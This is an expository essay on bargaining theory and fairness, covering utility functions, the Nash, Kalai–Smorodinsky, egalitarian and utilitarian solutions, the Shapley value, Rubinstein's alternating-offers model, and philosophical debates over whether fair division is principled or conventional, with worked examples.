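# Fairness intuitions and players' actual preferences in bargaining games

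## Bargaining games, money and utility

People bargain when they could all gain from an agreement but want different ones. A buyer and a seller bargain over a price, a union and an employer over wages, and two governments over the terms of trade. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has included a theory of bargaining since the mid-twentieth century. People unfamiliar with this theory still hold firm views about which agreement would be fair, and these views tend to concern something visible, such as money or hours of work. But game theorists start from what each party wants, all things considered. A 60–40 split of $100 may look unfair even when it is the division both people prefer.

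### Choosing a restaurant

Ada and Ben want to eat out together. Neither will go without the other, and if they cannot agree they will eat a cold dinner at home, which both like least. The table scores each person's options from 0 for the cold dinner to 1 for their favourite.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Thai restaurant | 1 | 0.3 |
| Pizzeria | 0.4 | 1 |
| Bistro | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Sandwich bar | 0.3 | 0.2 |
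| Cold dinner at home | 0 | 0 |

This is a *bargaining problem* because both can gain by agreeing but they prefer different agreements. The cold dinner is the *disagreement point*, what each of them gets if the talks fail. Both like the pizzeria better than the sandwich bar, so they can drop the sandwich bar at once. It is not on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where neither party can do better without the other doing worse.

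Ada and Ben both prefer tossing a coin, heads for Thai and tails for pizza, to the bistro, which looks like the natural compromise. The coin toss is worth 0.7 to Ada, halfway between 1 and 0.4, and 0.65 to Ben, halfway between 0.3 and 1. So once they allow lotteries over agreements, the bistro is also no longer on the frontier. They then only have to bargain over how to weight the coin.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, built lotteries into the theory. He pointed out that a fair bargain may be a lottery in which only one of the two people ends up benefiting. He also made strong idealisations, assuming that the bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, that each fully knows the other's tastes, and that neither can affect the other without consent. If Ada can hide the car keys until Ben gives in, Nash's simple case does not cover them.

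### Agreements that bind and agreements that do not

Game theorists study such situations in two ways. In *cooperative* game theory, they assume that agreements are binding and ask which of the possible agreements is reasonable, regardless of how the couple reached it. In *non-cooperative* game theory, they list each player's possible moves in order and ask which are best given what the others will do. A promise is then credible only if the player who made it will want to keep it when the time comes.

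The prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* works through at length, illustrates the difference. The police hold two partners in a robbery. If both keep silent, each gets two years. If both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose they have promised each other silence. Confessing cuts a prisoner's sentence from two years to none if the partner keeps the promise, and from ten years to five if the partner breaks it. Two people who care only about their own sentences will therefore both confess, and each will serve three years more than if both had kept silent. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk. A cooperative theorist would let the prisoners sign a binding contract, which would remove the problem.

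The usual test of a solution in non-cooperative theory is whether it is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every situation the player might face. Mutual confession is a Nash equilibrium, but mutual silence is not.

### What a utility function records

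The scores in the restaurant table are *utilities*. Jeremy Bentham's followers used the word to mean an amount of satisfaction, and most readers still understand it that way. Economists gave up this meaning in the twentieth century, largely because of Paul Samuelson, who redefined utility in terms of choice in 1938. A modern *utility function* is a set of numbers that represents a person's preferences. Bargaining theorists need one that covers preferences over lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes.

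John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out this kind in 1944, and Nash restated it in a page. He assumes that a person can compare any two prospects, and that the comparisons are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. And if two prizes are equally good, swapping one for the other inside a lottery leaves the lottery as good as it was. From these assumptions it follows that there are numbers *u* which are higher for better prospects and which average correctly over lotteries. If a lottery gives A with probability *p* and B otherwise, then

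*u*(lottery) = *p* · *u*(A) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(B).

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, set out a practical way to find the numbers for their experiments. An experimenter assigns 0 to Ben's worst option, the cold dinner, and 1 to his best, the pizzeria. The experimenter then offers him a choice between the bistro for certain and a gamble that gives him the pizzeria with probability *p* and the cold dinner otherwise. Ben takes the bistro when *p* is small and gambles when it is close to 1. He is indifferent when *p* is 0.6, so the bistro's utility for him is 0.6. This number describes which gambles he would accept, not how much he enjoys the food.

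The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we multiply all of Ben's numbers by 50 and add 10, the cold dinner becomes 10, the Thai restaurant 25, the bistro 40 and the pizzeria 60. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the pizzeria and a 40 per cent chance of the cold dinner is then worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40, which still equals the value of the bistro. Ben would make all the same choices as before. In general, if *u* represents someone's preferences, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

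Some comparisons between one person's utilities still hold after the change of scale. On both of Ben's scales, the step from the cold dinner to the bistro is twice the step from the cold dinner to the Thai restaurant. According to Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, saying that the step from A to A′ is larger than the step from B to B′ means that the person prefers an even gamble between A′ and B to an even gamble between B′ and A. Economists call a utility function that supports such comparisons *cardinal*. An *ordinal* one keeps only the ranking, so 3, 2 and 1 would work as well as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. *Utility comparison and the theory of games* contains a simple argument that a bargaining theory meeting certain minimal requirements can use cardinal utilities but not purely ordinal ones.

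Even with cardinal scores, two people's preferences alone don't determine which of them gained more. If the couple go to the bistro, Ada gains 0.5 over the cold dinner and Ben gains 0.6. Multiplying Ada's scores by ten changes nothing about her preferences, but she then gains 5 to his 0.6. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this, because it gives the same range to a man who would happily eat anything and to a woman whose whole week depends on the dinner.

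Saying that one person's gain is larger than another's requires a further judgement, called an *interpersonal comparison*. Many economists have held that such judgements are meaningless because nobody has access to another person's mind, but Harsanyi disagreed. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert might ask which friend would enjoy it most, and he saw no reason to call that question empty. He argued that differences in taste come from people's genes, upbringing and experience, so in principle we could use a single psychological law to calculate anyone's utility from their circumstances and character. In his view, our everyday comparisons are rough estimates of what we would calculate with that law. They are often wrong, especially across cultures, but they can be wrong only if there is a fact they are estimating. He admitted that he might never be able to tell whether the admirers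 of some very esoteric abstract art enjoyed it as much as they claimed.

Harsanyi also distinguished comparing *differences* in utility from comparing *levels* of utility, which people confuse. We have to compare differences to give the ticket to the friend who would gain most from it, and levels to help whoever is worst off. He may well be right that both comparisons make sense, but if they do, the information for them comes from psychology or sympathy and has to be added to a theory whose only inputs are each party's preferences.

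### Money is not utility

Roth and Malouf define a bargaining problem as a pair (*S*, *d*). *S* is the set of all pairs of expected utilities that the two players can reach by agreeing, including through lotteries, and *d* is the pair they get if they do not agree. *S* must contain at least one point that is better than *d* for both players. The definition includes only utilities, so it leaves out the restaurants, and it would also leave out the dollars in a bargain over cash.

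A player's *material payoff* is what they receive in money or goods. Nash allowed it to stand in for utility when each extra dollar matters about as much to a person as the last. This is often a fair approximation for small sums, but it can fail badly. Suppose Cara and Dan have 100 dollars to divide. Cara owes 50 dollars in rent tonight, while Dan wants a ticket that costs 100. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole sum, Cara might value 50 dollars at 0.9 and Dan might value it at 0.2. Cara would then choose a certain 50 dollars over an 80 per cent chance of 100, while Dan would take the chance. An even split gives them equal dollars, but nothing measured here shows that it benefits them equally.

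Players may also care about what others receive. Game theorists say a player has *social preferences* when her preferences depend on other people's payoffs or intentions as well as on her own payoff. In the simplest case, she values an outcome at her own money plus *w* times the other player's money, where *w* is her *altruism weight*. If *w* is one half and there are 100 dollars to divide, she values keeping everything at 100, an even split at 75 and giving everything away at 50. These values already include her concern for the other player, so adding more for her generosity would count it twice. The same applies to envy and to a liking for even splits.

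For this reason game theory does not assume that players are selfish, although critics often think it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two saints who want nothing for themselves. One is devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogotá, and they face a prisoner's dilemma over an aid agency's donation.

*Testing game theory* (Weibull, 2000) uses the term *game protocol* for the order of moves and the money that follows from each. An experimenter can fix the protocol, but it becomes a game only when combined with the players' preferences, which the experimenter does not control. Preferences can even depend on how an outcome came about. For example, a person may refuse 50 dollars on learning that the giver stole it, but gladly take the same sum from someone else.

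### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

Research on fairness often uses two games. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money between himself and a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if she refuses, both get nothing. In the *dictator game*, one player divides the sum and the other has no say.

In the dictator game, a dictator who wants only money for herself keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, a selfish responder accepts any positive offer, since rejecting it would leave her with nothing. A selfish proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount possible, or perhaps nothing, because the responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of zero.

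Selfishness alone does not imply that prediction, however. Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that every possible division is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, even between selfish players. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything below 40 dollars out of 100, and the proposer offers exactly 40. He cannot gain by offering less, because she would refuse, and offering more only costs him money. She cannot gain by changing her plan, because she is already getting the 40. The same reasoning works for 10 dollars or for 90. To predict an offer of the smallest coin, theorists also require a plan to be sensible even in situations that never arise, which they call *subgame perfection*. A selfish responder would accept an actual offer of 39, so her plan to refuse it does not meet this requirement.

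In Weibull's even smaller version of the game, the proposer can offer an even split, which takes effect automatically, or a 90/10 split, which the responder can refuse, leaving both with nothing. If both players are selfish, the prediction is that the proposer offers 90/10 and the responder accepts. Weibull counts five assumptions behind this prediction: the responder prefers getting 10 to both getting nothing; she acts on her preferences; the proposer knows these two things; he prefers 90 to 50; and he acts on his knowledge and preferences. If only the first assumption changes, so that she would rather both got nothing than accept 10, she will refuse the 90/10 split. He foresees this and offers the even split, and neither player has made a mistake. An even offer alone is therefore not evidence that people reason badly or that equilibrium theory is wrong.

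Güth and Kocher report that the most frequent offer in experiments is half, and most people would call that offer fair. It is less clear what that judgment expresses. One view is that fair division follows from general principles, which any careful reasoner could work out in any society. Another is that a fairness standard is a convention, which people follow because they expect one another to, and that a different one might have served as well. Others place fairness among the things people want, alongside money and sometimes in competition with it, so that it belongs in the utility function. And some hold that insisting on a fair share is a strategy, because others will offer less to people who are known to settle for less. All four views fit an even split between two strangers with equal claims, so telling them apart requires less tidy cases.

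## The view that fair division follows from general principles

Two people who can't agree on a deal may still agree on what makes a way of choosing one fair. For example, it shouldn't matter which of them we list first, and they shouldn't end up with one deal when another would be better for both. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks an agreement for every bargaining problem. If only one such rule meets a few requirements like these, anyone who accepts the requirements has to accept the agreement it picks, whatever the customs of their society, and nobody has to judge whose need is greater.

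Nash made an argument of this kind in 1950. He mainly asked what two rational bargainers should expect to get, but he also called the answer a fair bargain. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, separates these two uses of a bargaining solution, predicting what negotiators will do and advising them as an arbitrator would. An axiom that suits one use may not suit the other.

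### Nash's axioms

Suppose Emma and Felix can sign deal A, which gives Emma a utility of 40 and Felix 60, or deal B, which gives Emma 100 and Felix 15. If they sign neither, both get 0. They can also toss a weighted coin that selects deal B with probability *p* and otherwise deal A. Emma's expected utility is then 40 + 60*p* and Felix's is 60 − 45*p*, so Emma wants *p* to be high and Felix wants it to be low.

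Nash's theory places four conditions, or *axioms*, on the rule that chooses for them:

- Pareto optimality: the rule never picks an agreement when another one is better for both players.
- Symmetry: if the set of possible utilities looks the same after the players swap places, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: if we multiply one player's utilities by a positive number, or add a constant to them, the rule still picks the same agreement.
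- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks an agreement from a large set, and we remove some of the other agreements, it still picks the same one.

Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. Scale invariance follows because the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. He defended independence by arguing that if Emma and Felix would choose a certain lottery from a long list, they should be willing to promise each other not to pursue some of the others, since they weren't going to choose those anyway. The promise shortens the list but gives them no reason to change their choice. Critics have attacked independence more than the other axioms.

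Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

For Emma and Felix the product is (40 + 60*p*)(60 − 45*p*), which is largest when *p* is 1/3. Emma then expects 60 and Felix 45. The product is 2,700, compared with 2,400 for deal A and 1,500 for deal B.

Nash's proof shows why these principles lead to the product. Scale invariance lets us divide Emma's utilities by 60 and Felix's by 45. The one-third lottery is then worth 1 to each of them, deal A is worth 2/3 and 4/3, and deal B is worth 5/3 and 1/3. Each of these pairs adds up to 2, and no available agreement has a higher total. Now suppose a larger problem contains every pair of non-negative utilities that adds up to 2 or less. This problem is symmetric, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality each player gets 1. The real problem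 is the larger one with some agreements removed, and it still contains the pair (1, 1), so by independence Emma and Felix should choose that pair.

The proof would not work for any other lottery. For example, an even coin gives Emma 70 and Felix 37.5. If we rescale so that these become 1 and 1, deal A is worth about 0.57 and 1.6, which add up to more than 2. The real problem then contains an agreement that the symmetric one lacks, so we can't get the real problem by removing agreements from the symmetric one.

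Mathematicians have also reached Nash's solution from other axioms, which makes it seem less dependent on the ones he chose. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that one can replace Pareto optimality with individual rationality, the condition that players do better with an agreement than without one. In 1988, Terje Lensberg replaced independence with a stability condition for larger groups. Under this condition, if we fix some players' payoffs at what the rule gives them and let the others renegotiate, the others should get the same payoffs as before. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of how agents who can't communicate might still cooperate, finds this condition very appealing.

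The division that maximizes the product of the players' gains can look unequal. In Nash's own example, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but these numbers are on separate scales and can't be compared. When both can also pay in money, and each values every dollar equally over the range at stake, the same rule gives them equal profits.

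### Three other rules

Independence has the awkward consequence that a player can end up worse off when one of his options improves. Suppose deal B becomes worth 40 to Felix instead of 15, and nothing else changes. The largest product is now at deal B (100 × 40 = 4,000), so the Nash solution is B with probability 1. Felix now gets 40 instead of 45.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a rule that avoids this. They kept Nash's other three axioms and replaced independence with *individual monotonicity*, which requires that a player not end up with less when new agreements become possible and the other player's best possible payoff stays the same. A player's best possible payoff is the most they could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. It is 100 for Emma and 60 for Felix. Only one rule satisfies these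 axioms. It gives both players the same fraction of their best possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the original problem, *p* is 4/9 and each player gets two thirds of their best possible payoff. After deal B improves, Felix's utility rises from 40 to about 47.

Even the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can penalise a player when opportunities grow. Suppose a new deal would give Emma 200 and Felix nothing. Emma's best possible payoff doubles, and Felix's share under the solution falls from 40 to about 33. This can't happen under the *egalitarian* rule, which Ehud Kalai described in 1977. That rule gives both players the largest possible equal gain over disagreement. Both get about 51.4 in the original problem and about 54.5 when the new deal is available.

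The *utilitarian* rule picks the agreement with the largest sum of utilities. Deal B adds up to 115 and deal A to 100, so the rule picks B with no coin toss. Harsanyi gave the main argument for using sums. Suppose someone ranks lotteries consistently, wants a compromise between several people's preferences, and never ranks one prospect below another that is no better for anybody. Treutlein explains that she must then be maximising some weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The sum also doesn't depend on what people would get without an agreement. Treutlein gives an example in which a standard statistical way of setting the weights leaves one player with −1 when she could have had 0 by refusing to compromise.

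### Changing the units

If we double Felix's utilities, deal A is worth 120 to him and deal B is worth 30. As with Ben's restaurant scores, changing the scale doesn't change his preferences.

| Rule | Probability of deal B | Emma's utility | Felix's utility | Probability of deal B after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.19 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 0.53 |
| Nash | 0.33 | 60 | 45 | 0.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.44 | 66.7 | 40 | 0.44 |
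| Utilitarian sum | 1 | 100 | 15 | 0 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky lotteries stay the same because both rules are scale invariant. The egalitarian rule now gives Emma's favourite deal a higher probability, because Felix seems to gain a lot from any agreement and Emma has to get more to match him. The utilitarian rule instead gives Felix his favourite deal, A, for certain, because it now has the larger sum of utilities, 160 against 130.

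Business negotiators have made both of these arguments about the same money. Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, describes a negotiation between his small company and a partner 2,000 times its size over how to split a $5 million saving. The partner asked for 80 per cent, arguing that money mattered much less to it, so it needed more dollars to gain as much as the small company would. Nalebuff's side replied that a partner who cared so little about the money could easily give up 80 per cent of it.

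Whether the effect of doubling counts against a rule depends on what the numbers mean. If they only represent Felix's choices between gambles, doubling them adds no information, so a fair agreement can't depend on it. But if they measure how much better his life goes, doubling them means that he benefits twice as much as we thought, and many people would consider that relevant to what is fair. The scale-invariant rules avoid interpersonal comparisons by ignoring this information even when we have it. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules use it, so their results are only as reliable as our comparisons of how much each player benefits.

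### Paying people for what they contribute

The rules so far divide the gains of an agreement that needs everyone's consent. In larger groups, some people could also cooperate without the others. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for such cases in 1953, assuming that the players can transfer what they produce one for one, as they can with money. Write *v*(*S*) for what a group *S* can produce alone and |*S*| for the number of its members. If there are *n* players in all, player *i* receives

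φᵢ = Σ [(|*S*| − 1)! (*n* − |*S*|)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that includes *i*. The second bracket is the amount that *i* adds to the group. The first is the chance that *i* completes exactly that group if the players arrive one at a time in random order. The *Shapley value* is therefore a player's average contribution over all possible orders of arrival.

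Suppose Greta owns an oven, and Hugo and Iris can bake. The oven earns 60 dollars a day with one baker and 90 with two, and nobody earns anything without both the oven and a baker. Greta adds nothing if she arrives first, 60 dollars if she arrives second, and 90 if she arrives last. Each position is equally likely, so she receives the average, 50 dollars. Hugo and Iris receive 20 each.

Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, lists three axioms that only this formula satisfies. First, the players share out everything they produce and give nothing to anyone who never adds anything. Second, players in the same position get the same amount. Third, if the group runs two separate projects, each player's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares from the two. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, calls the value a good normative answer, because people who contribute more to their groups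 should be paid more. But the calculation takes Greta's ownership of the oven as given. If she stole it from Hugo, *v* and her 50 dollars would stay the same.

### What happens when the bargainers make offers

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, proposed deriving a solution in two ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. The best-known such model is Ariel Rubinstein's from 1982. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if she refuses, they swap roles in the next round. A slice received one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same slice now.

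A responder who refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round. If the proposer can expect a share *x*, refusing is worth δ*x* to her now, so she accepts δ*x* and refuses anything less. The proposer keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − δ*x*, or *x* = 1/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.9 the proposer gets about 53 per cent, and when δ is 0.99 he gets just over 50. Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the players agree at once and neither relies on a threat they would not carry out.

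In a version by Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky, the players fear a breakdown of the talks instead of delay. Suppose every refusal carries a 10 per cent risk that Emma and Felix both end up with 0. If Emma makes the first proposal, she offers a lottery worth 63.2 to her and 42.6 to Felix. If Felix does, he offers one worth 56.8 to her and 47.4 to himself. Each offers the other 90 per cent of what the other would get by making the next proposal, because a refusal leaves a 90 per cent chance that the talks continue. Going from Emma's proposal to Felix's therefore multiplies her utility by 0.9 and divides his by 0.9, so the product of their utilities is the same in both. The proposals lie on either side of the Nash solution of (60, 45), where the product is largest, and approach it as the risk falls. With a risk of 1 per cent, they are (60.3, 44.8) and (59.7, 45.2).

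The Shapley value has similar support. *Bargaining and Value* presents a single model of negotiation among any number of people. The model leads to the Shapley value when people can transfer utility freely, and to the Nash solution when nobody can gain without everyone's agreement.

These results are good evidence that the Nash solution describes what equally patient, selfish and well-informed people would agree to. They also show that the solution depends on bargaining power. In Rubinstein's model, if the pie loses value twice as fast for one player as for the other, and offers come quickly, the impatient player gets about a third. Theorists can build such differences into Nash's formula by dropping symmetry and giving each player's gain an exponent equal to that player's bargaining strength. If Emma's strength is *w* and Felix's is 1 − *w*, the probability of deal B is 2*w* − 2/3 for any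 *w* between 1/3 and 5/6. This probability rises from 1/3 at equal strength to 0.53 if Emma has 60 per cent of the strength, and Felix's utility falls from 45 to 36.

Caution works in the same way. Kıbrıs considers a country negotiating to join the European Union. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. If both sides are indifferent to risk, the Nash solution sets the tariff at half of its maximum. If the country becomes more averse to risk, the tariff drops to a third of the maximum. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, also finds that the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share, in a model where each player chooses how tough to be and toughness can prevent a deal. So if poverty makes people cautious, it also reduces their share. That may be an accurate prediction, but few people would use it to argue that the smaller share is fair.

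Bargainers can also gain by hiding their aversion to risk. When they divide a single good by the Nash solution, and everyone knows only that each wants more of it, each does best by acting as indifferent to risk as possible. Kıbrıs reports that they then divide the good equally, whatever their true attitudes to risk.

### Philosophers who used the rules as ethics

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to use game theory formally on an ethical problem. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) imagined two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturb each other when they play. He worked out how an arbitrator should divide the evenings between them and gave the trumpeter more. The trumpeter prefers both of them playing at once to silence,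 while the pianist prefers silence, so the trumpeter has less to lose if they fail to agree. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that giving people what they can win by their power to threaten is not a conception of justice.

David Gauthier tried to meet this kind of objection in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that morality consists of the constraints that rational people would accept for their mutual advantage. He measured each person's concession as a fraction of the most they could have hoped to gain, and chose the terms that make the largest such fraction as small as possible. With two people, this gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which Emma and Felix each concede one third. Gauthier also excluded from the starting point anything people gained by making others worse off. This deals with the stolen oven, but it relies on a moral view about property and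 harm that none of the bargaining axioms supplies.

On a rival interpretation that keeps the mathematics but not the claim about justice, the rules identify a neutral point at which two parties can avoid a destructive conflict. Even aliens who share none of our values would probably find this point. Someone who bargains selfishly over restaurants will bargain just as hard whether he cares a lot about food or only a little. His negotiations depend on what each side can get if the talks fail, whereas people who ask what is fair also consider who cares more. The neutral point may therefore differ from the fair agreement.

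Treutlein looks for a neutral point for practical reasons. The agents he studies are in parts of the universe that cannot affect each other, so they need an agreement that each would expect the others to think of. He suggests the Nash solution, because agents who look for plausible axioms may find the same ones. He adds that this is a judgement of psychological plausibility, not a game-theoretic proof. The neutral reading is easier to defend than the moral one because it is a weaker claim, but it still leaves a choice between rules. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, which are all easy to accept as neutral.

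### When people favour different axioms

If Emma prefers Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms and Felix prefers Nash's, each has a principled argument for the rule that gives them more. Kıbrıs describes a procedure for settling this, which Eric van Damme published in 1986. Each player names a rule. If the two rules conflict, the players remove every agreement that would give either player more than their own rule did, and apply both rules again to what is left. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to name Nash's. This counts in favour of Nash's rule, although players who don't already accept van Damme's procedure have no reason to be bound by its result.

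Nalebuff looks for rules that give the same answer whether people compare their gains over disagreement or their sacrifices from the best they could have had. Nash's axioms can give different answers for the two comparisons. Nalebuff scales each player's utility from 0 for disagreement to 1 for their best outcome. With a weaker version of independence, any efficient rule that gives the same answer both ways must then fall between the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the outcome with the largest sum of utilities. Deal A adds up to 1.4 on these scales and deal B to 1.25, so Emma and Felix could choose anything from deal A for certain to a 4/9 chance of deal B and deal A otherwise.

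Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, question whether a rule should always produce a single ranking of agreements. Suppose one agreement is equal but modest, another is unequal but has a much higher total, and we can't say which is better. If a third agreement becomes available that gives everyone more than the modest one, we should drop the modest one and keep the other two. This is incompatible with the version of independence that applies to rules with several answers. Weakening that condition gives a family of rules that includes Nash's and its weighted versions and, at the other extreme, a rule that rejects only agreements that everyone could improve on. In between are rules that reject an agreement only when several weighted versions of Nash's formula all rank some other agreement above it. If an arbitrator is unsure of Emma's proper weight but puts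 it between 0.4 and 0.6, such a rule accepts every probability of deal B from 0.13 to 0.53, and Emma and Felix have to choose among these on some other basis.

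## The view that fairness standards are conventions

According to the convention view, standards for dividing things are like rules about which side of the road to drive on. People drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France, and nobody thinks either side is the correct one. If Emma and Felix can't choose between Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule on principle, they can use whichever one the people around them use.

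Much of this view's appeal comes from the difficulties of its main rival. Nobody has yet shown that any of these rules binds all bargainers, whatever their customs. Attempts to show this face five problems, each of which can be partly answered.

### Preferences supply no common unit

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules compare one person's gain with another's. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Garrabrant (2022) uses two *Sesame Street* characters to show why this is difficult. Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from every cookie, so a rule that maximises the sum of utilities gives him almost everything. Oscar the Grouch gets hardly any utility from anything, so a rule that raises the lowest utility spends almost everything on him. If we know only people's preferences, we can put anyone in either character's position by changing the units in which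 we measure their utility.

Garrabrant avoids this problem by using Nash's rule, which picks the agreement that has both the largest sum and the largest minimum when utilities are measured in the right units. For Emma and Felix, these are the units from Nash's proof, in which the one-third lottery gives each of them 1 and every other agreement gives at least one of them less than 1.

Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* derives Nash's rule from a weak principle of justice. One pair of utilities is better than another if both numbers are higher, either as they stand or after the two people swap places. Suppose we multiply Felix's utilities by 1.58. The even coin is then worth 70 to Emma and about 59 to Felix, and the one-third lottery is worth 60 to Emma and about 71 to Felix. Swapping the lottery's numbers gives about 71 and 60, which are both higher than the even coin's. Every agreement except Nash's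 loses a comparison like this for some choice of units.

Neither argument needs a common unit, which will not satisfy people who think that fairness depends on how much each side benefits. Commenters on Garrabrant's post disagreed about this. Anthony DiGiovanni pointed out that utilitarians usually care about welfare, which differs from getting what one wants. If someone kicks a puppy and DiGiovanni never hears about it, this thwarts his goals but makes him no worse off. He also doubted that most utilitarians would feel obliged to make paper clips if 99.99 per cent of all agents wanted nothing else. Caspar Oesterheld answered that utility functions have a fairly solid foundation in consistent preferences, and that he knew of no such foundation for numerical measures of welfare.

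They may have been answering different questions. Felix's preferences determine which deals he will accept, but not how well his life is going. It is worse for one person to be tortured than for another to get a speck of dust in their eye, whatever scale we use for their preferences.

### The starting point can contain threats

Suppose Jonas and Karin are dividing 100 dollars and value every dollar equally. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. Now suppose Jonas can burn down Karin's shed, which is worth 40 dollars to her, and they both know he will if the talks fail. The rule now gives Jonas 70 and Karin 30. Each is then 70 dollars better off than if the talks had failed, since Karin also keeps her shed.

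Rawls's remark about threats applies directly to this case. He later added that a fair agreement has to eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, in a passage that Otsuka (2025) quotes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. Brian Barry raised the related worry in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that if justice consists only of terms that people accept for mutual advantage, it offers little to anyone too weak to help or harm the others.

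The economist John Roemer criticised the whole approach in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986). As with Greta's oven, the theory can't distinguish an earned strong position from a stolen one. Scanlon generally agreed with his criticisms in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986).

Gauthier's correction to the starting point would take away Jonas's extra 20 dollars, but it relies on Gauthier's moral view about property and harm. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the economist and game theorist Ken Binmore (2007) argues that working fairness norms do not replace power, and only help people settle on one of the many ways of balancing it. If the agreement ignores what Jonas can do, he has a reason to break it. That may explain why such an agreement wouldn't last, but Rawls was asking whether it would be just.

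### The answer depends on who counts as a player

A factory produces nothing without its owner, and each of its ten workers adds 1 to its output. If the eleven people arrive in random order, the owner comes after five workers on average, so his Shapley value is 5. A worker adds 1 if she arrives after the owner and nothing otherwise, so each worker gets 0.5.

Now suppose one person owns the building and another owns the machines, and the factory needs both. Each worker adds 1 only if both owners are already there, which happens in a third of the possible orders. The factory still produces 10, but the ten workers get 3.33 between them and the two owners get 6.67. With nine necessary owners, the workers would share 1 of the same 10.

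An owner could therefore try to raise his share by putting the machines in his brother's name. The workers could respond by adding players of their own, such as the people who built the factory, the scientists whose research went into the machines, and the parents who left the owner his money, since the formula sets no limit on who can be added.

In the owners' defence, two people who can each shut down a factory have more bargaining power than one. *Balanced externalities and the Shapley value* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2018) derives the value partly from a condition on how mergers between players affect the others, and connects it to the threats people have in bargaining. If the brother is only a name on a document, we can give each owner half the weight of a worker. Each unit of output needs both owners and one worker, so dividing it by weight gives the worker half, and the owners together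 get 5 again. But we could choose these weights only by first deciding that the two owners were really one player.

### A player may do better by ignoring the rule

The utilitarian rule depends only on the Pareto frontier, as do some other proposed rules. Suppose such a rule picks the one-third lottery for Emma and Felix, which gives Emma 60 and Felix 45. Emma then finds that she can walk away and do something worth 70 to her and nothing to Felix. This option isn't on the frontier, because a fair coin flip between deals A and B would give her the same 70 and Felix 37.5. The frontier therefore doesn't change and the rule still picks the one-third lottery, but Emma has no reason to accept 60 when she can get 70 alone.

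The obvious fix is to count Emma's 70 as her disagreement payoff. Nash's rule then gives her 95 and Felix 18.75, so she will stay. However, her outside option now has a large effect on Felix's share, and it would have the same effect even if she had acquired it unjustly.

In larger groups, an agreement also has to satisfy every group that could leave together. Game theorists call the set of agreements that do this the *core*, and it can be empty. If any two of three people can take 100 dollars and exclude the third, every division of the money leaves some pair with less than 100 dollars between them. That pair can do better by leaving, so no rule can give every group a reason to stay.

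### Choosing a rule is another bargain

Emma prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery, which gives her 66.7 and Felix 40, to Nash's, which gives her 60 and Felix 45. Suppose they treat the choice between the two lotteries as a new bargaining problem, in which both get 0 if they can't agree. Applying Nash's rule gives Nash's lottery again, while applying the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives a mixture of the two lotteries, with about 63.2 for Emma and 42.6 for Felix. So they still disagree, and they could repeat the exercise without ever finding a rule that both had reason to accept from the start.

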